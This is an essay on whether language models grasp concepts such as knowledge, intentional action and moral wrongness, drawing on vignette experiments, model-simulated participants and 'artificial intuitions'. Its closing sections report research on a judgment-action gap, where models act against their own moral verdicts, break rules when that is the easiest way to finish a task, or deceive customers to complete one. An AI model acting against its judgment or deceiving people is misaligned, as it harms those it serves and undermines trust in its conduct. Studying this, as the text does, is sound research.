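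On a causal theory of reference, vignettes are almost irrelevant to whether a model refers to knowledge. A model could get every Gettier case wrong and still refer to knowledge, just as someone who thinks that Andromeda is a star still refers to a galaxy. But referring to something requires much less than grasping the concept of it. Causal theories also work best for names and natural kinds, such as water, and it is doubtful that knowledge is a natural kind.

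The third kind of theory, on which having a concept is an ability to classify, is closest to what vignette experiments measure, but it needs an account of mistakes. If a model's concept of knowledge covered whatever the model called knowledge, the model could never misapply it, and there would be no concept to apply. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers amplified an internal feature of Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then described its own physical form as the bridge, which certainly looks like a misapplication. Some philosophers hold that a concept-user only has to be open to correction by others, and models plausibly meet that condition both in training and in use.

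Millière and Buckner describe how a researcher could use a model's activations to show that it has misrepresented something, rather than just produced a wrong word. Suppose a model says Priya knows the kiln is on when she is right only by luck. The researcher first checks whether the model's activations encode "not luck". If they do, the researcher changes that part of the activations to "luck", leaves the rest alone, and sees whether the answer becomes "doesn't know". If it does, that would suggest that the model was mistaken about Priya's luck but applied its concept of knowledge correctly. Nobody has tried this with knowledge, but the steps are the same as in their own example, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

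Other philosophers think that models already meet the main theories' conditions for representing the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions, including that an internal state carries information about the world and that it helps to cause behaviour. One of their examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. A probe could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model had evidently learned to represent something about the board position from the moves alone. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because it is an open question whether models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

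Researchers disagree about this as much as philosophers do. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Many models now take images too, which changes the question somewhat. But taking images is not the same as experiencing the world, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment, presenting dilemmas as pictures made models less sensitive to morally relevant features.

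*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits models with a good deal of functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the embodied, experiential understanding of people. This compromise suits vignette research because vignettes can test only functional understanding.

### When people get it wrong

So far, human answers have served as the standard, but they also depend on things unrelated to the concept, such as the order of the stories. A model that answered each story on its merits would not match these order effects, and this mismatch would not count against its grasp of the concept.

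Nunes and colleagues conclude that matching people's answers is neither sufficient nor necessary for competence, because a model can match people by memorising their answers, and some human answers reflect limits that models don't share. In the experiment that reminded models that they had only four seconds to answer, real time pressure produced the human pattern. Nunes and colleagues argue that GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, which ignored the reminder, applied the concept of a rule as someone with enough time to think would.

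If agreement with people counts as mastery, and disagreement counts as mastery free from human limits, no result could count against this argument. To avoid this problem, researchers need to decide before the experiment which features should matter and which shouldn't, and give reasons that don't depend on how the models answer. Time pressure is an easy example, since hardly anyone thinks that whether a visitor's dog breaks a rule depends on how long the judge has to decide.

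Other cases are much harder to interpret. Suppose a model classifies the chairman's harming and helping the environment as both intentional or both unintentional. If the Knobe effect is a mistake that people make under the influence of blame, the model hasn't made it. If the effect is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, the model lacks that concept. More data from models won't settle which account of the effect is right.

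A difference between a model and people also doesn't show that the model is less biased. Oh and Demberg found that models' moral choices changed with the labels on the options, and Cheung and colleagues found a bias toward answering "no" that people don't share. Both are errors by any standard. Models' biases only partly overlap with people's, so a model could avoid all the familiar human errors and still be unreliable.

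### Models in place of participants

If models' answers resemble people's, researchers could save time and money by surveying models instead, since they can simulate a thousand participants in a morning. This proposal became prominent in 2023, when Dillion and colleagues reported their correlation of 0.95.

Long and Laskowski (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, responded that people are indispensable to moral psychology in several ways. One problem is that researchers need human data to check whether the simulation is right, and once they have those data, they have little need for the model. People's judgments can also change after a model's training data ends.

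Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, explains why some researchers trust simulations and others don't. Those who trust them tend to think a good track record is enough. We already rely on many computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step, because they have predicted well so far. On this view, if language models reproduce the patterns in human answers, that gives us a reason to treat them as models of the human mind, at least for similar tasks. Those who distrust simulations want to know how models produce their answers, since a system can get the right result through a process people don't use and then fail without warning on the next question. They look for parallels between how models work and how the mind or brain works.

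Flórez Sánchez takes a middle position, regarding models as aids to exploration whose results need other support. He adds that the techniques needed for accurate simulations have made them slower and more expensive than researchers first hoped.

The sceptics don't really need the argument about mechanisms, however, because a track record justifies trust only if it is good, and the models' record so far is poor in the respect that matters most for experiments. Cui and colleagues' models produced significant effects in most cases where people had shown none, and the models in *HumanStudy-Bench* made some effects far too large and others far too small. Researchers can't use models with those faults to find out which features of a story influence people. Models are still useful for preparing a study, for instance for finding a confusing sentence in a vignette before participants read it.

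Grasping a concept is also different from being able to replace human participants. A model that always applied the concept of knowledge carefully would be a poor substitute for them, because it would not reproduce their inattention, order effects and loose uses of "know".

### Artificial intuitions

*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* suggests that philosophers use models' responses to thought experiments as evidence without expecting them to match or predict people's. Human participants often misunderstand the stories and react to irrelevant details. If models could avoid both faults, their responses might be better evidence than people's.

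The test case is free will, where misunderstanding is a serious problem. In many experiments, participants judge whether people in a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, can act freely and be responsible for what they do. Compatibilists say that they can, and incompatibilists that they can't. *Philosophical Intuitions in the Free Will Debate* (Inarimori, 2025) discusses two mistakes that participants make. Some don't realize that determinism leaves no alternative outcomes, which may lead them to give compatibilist answers. Others think determinism means that people's thoughts and decisions have no effect on what they do, which may lead them to give incompatibilist answers. If a survey ignores these mistakes, both its compatibilist and its incompatibilist answers could reflect misreadings.

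Models had the hoped-for advantage in understanding the stories, but framing and question order still swayed their verdicts. The paper concludes that models would need substantial technical improvement before philosophers could prefer the models' intuitions to people's.

Suppose developers fix this, and a future model interprets every story correctly and is unaffected by framing or order. Its verdicts would be consistent but not necessarily correct. A program that answered "not free" to every question would also be unaffected by framing. There are no agreed correct answers about free will to check against, so we can't directly show that the model's judgments are better than ours.

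The value of an AI's intuitions also depends on what they are supposed to be evidence of. Inarimori accepts that unbiased AI intuitions could be worth more than human ones, but argues that the judgments of ordinary people should count most in the debate about free will. Philosophers on each side have claimed that their theory fits what people think, and they can't settle a conflict between their own intuitions by consulting them again. Inarimori deals with human error by measuring it, and in his experiment most people who had understood determinism correctly gave compatibilist answers, at least about specific immoral acts.

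Ordinary speakers set the standard for any folk concept, including what "know" means in ordinary speech, so there is no independent standard by which a model's judgments could be more accurate than theirs. A model's judgment could still be better than a hurried participant's if it matches what people would say after reading the story carefully and thinking it over. Researchers can check this by giving people more time and better explanations and seeing whether their answers move towards the model's.

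Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that current AI systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites doubters to try the best models on their own dilemmas. May acknowledges that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. But he objects that talk of moral expertise assumes an ability that we don't yet have adequate tests for.

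May is right that people's preference for an answer doesn't show where it came from, since they would often prefer fluent and considerate prose. But he also believes that current systems lack moral competence, and the absence of good tests doesn't support that view either, so the question should stay open.

### Verdicts, definitions and conduct

One reason to run these experiments was the hope that a model could learn a concept from human text without anybody defining it. If a model gives the right verdict on every story in a test, its developers know how it classifies those stories and can reasonably guess how it would classify similar ones. But they still don't have a definition they could inspect for mistakes, and the model may be following one of the many concepts that fit the tested stories and differ only on untested cases. Those cases may matter most for an AI system that does new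 kinds of work in new circumstances.

Developers must also decide whether they want the folk concept at all. Andow (2020), in *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*, proposes that philosophers who appeal to cases are often better understood as working out what a concept should be like than as describing the one we have. On this view, the reaction to Smith and the ten coins shows that we want a concept of knowledge that separates lucky guesses from beliefs we can rely on, whether or not our present word does so. If people's moral judgments shift with the order of the questions, a model trained to match their verdicts faithfully would shift too, and hardly anyone would want that. It is much less clear whether to keep the Knobe effect or the special weight that people give to family.

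A model that has the right concept may still not act on it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies this problem, which it calls the judgment-action gap. A model first judges, as an observer, which option in a scenario is right. It then faces a matched scenario as the agent, and the researchers log what it does. A gap means that the model acted against its own judgment. According to the paper, whether a model acts on its judgment depends on post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which examines decisions about allocating healthcare, cites other work that found that models' decisions diverged from their stated moral positions.

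The models in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* made decisions that matched their judgments, so a gap between the two isn't inevitable. But deciding what to do in a described dilemma is a less demanding test than acting in the middle of a task, where breaking a rule may be the easiest way to finish.

A gap between judgment and action doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of wrongness. People also do things they believe are wrong, a mismatch that moral psychologists have studied for decades. If anything, a model has to classify an act as wrong before its behaviour can contradict that classification. Some stricter accounts reserve moral competence for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that current models lack moral competence in this sense.

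Whichever account is right, a developer who wants to know whether a model will deceive customers has to test it in situations where deceiving them would help it complete a task. The model's verdicts on stories about doctors who lie to their patients can show whether it recognises deception and when it considers deception wrong. Those verdicts make the test results easier to interpret, because a model that misleads a customer without recognising the deception needs a different remedy from one that recognises it and goes ahead.
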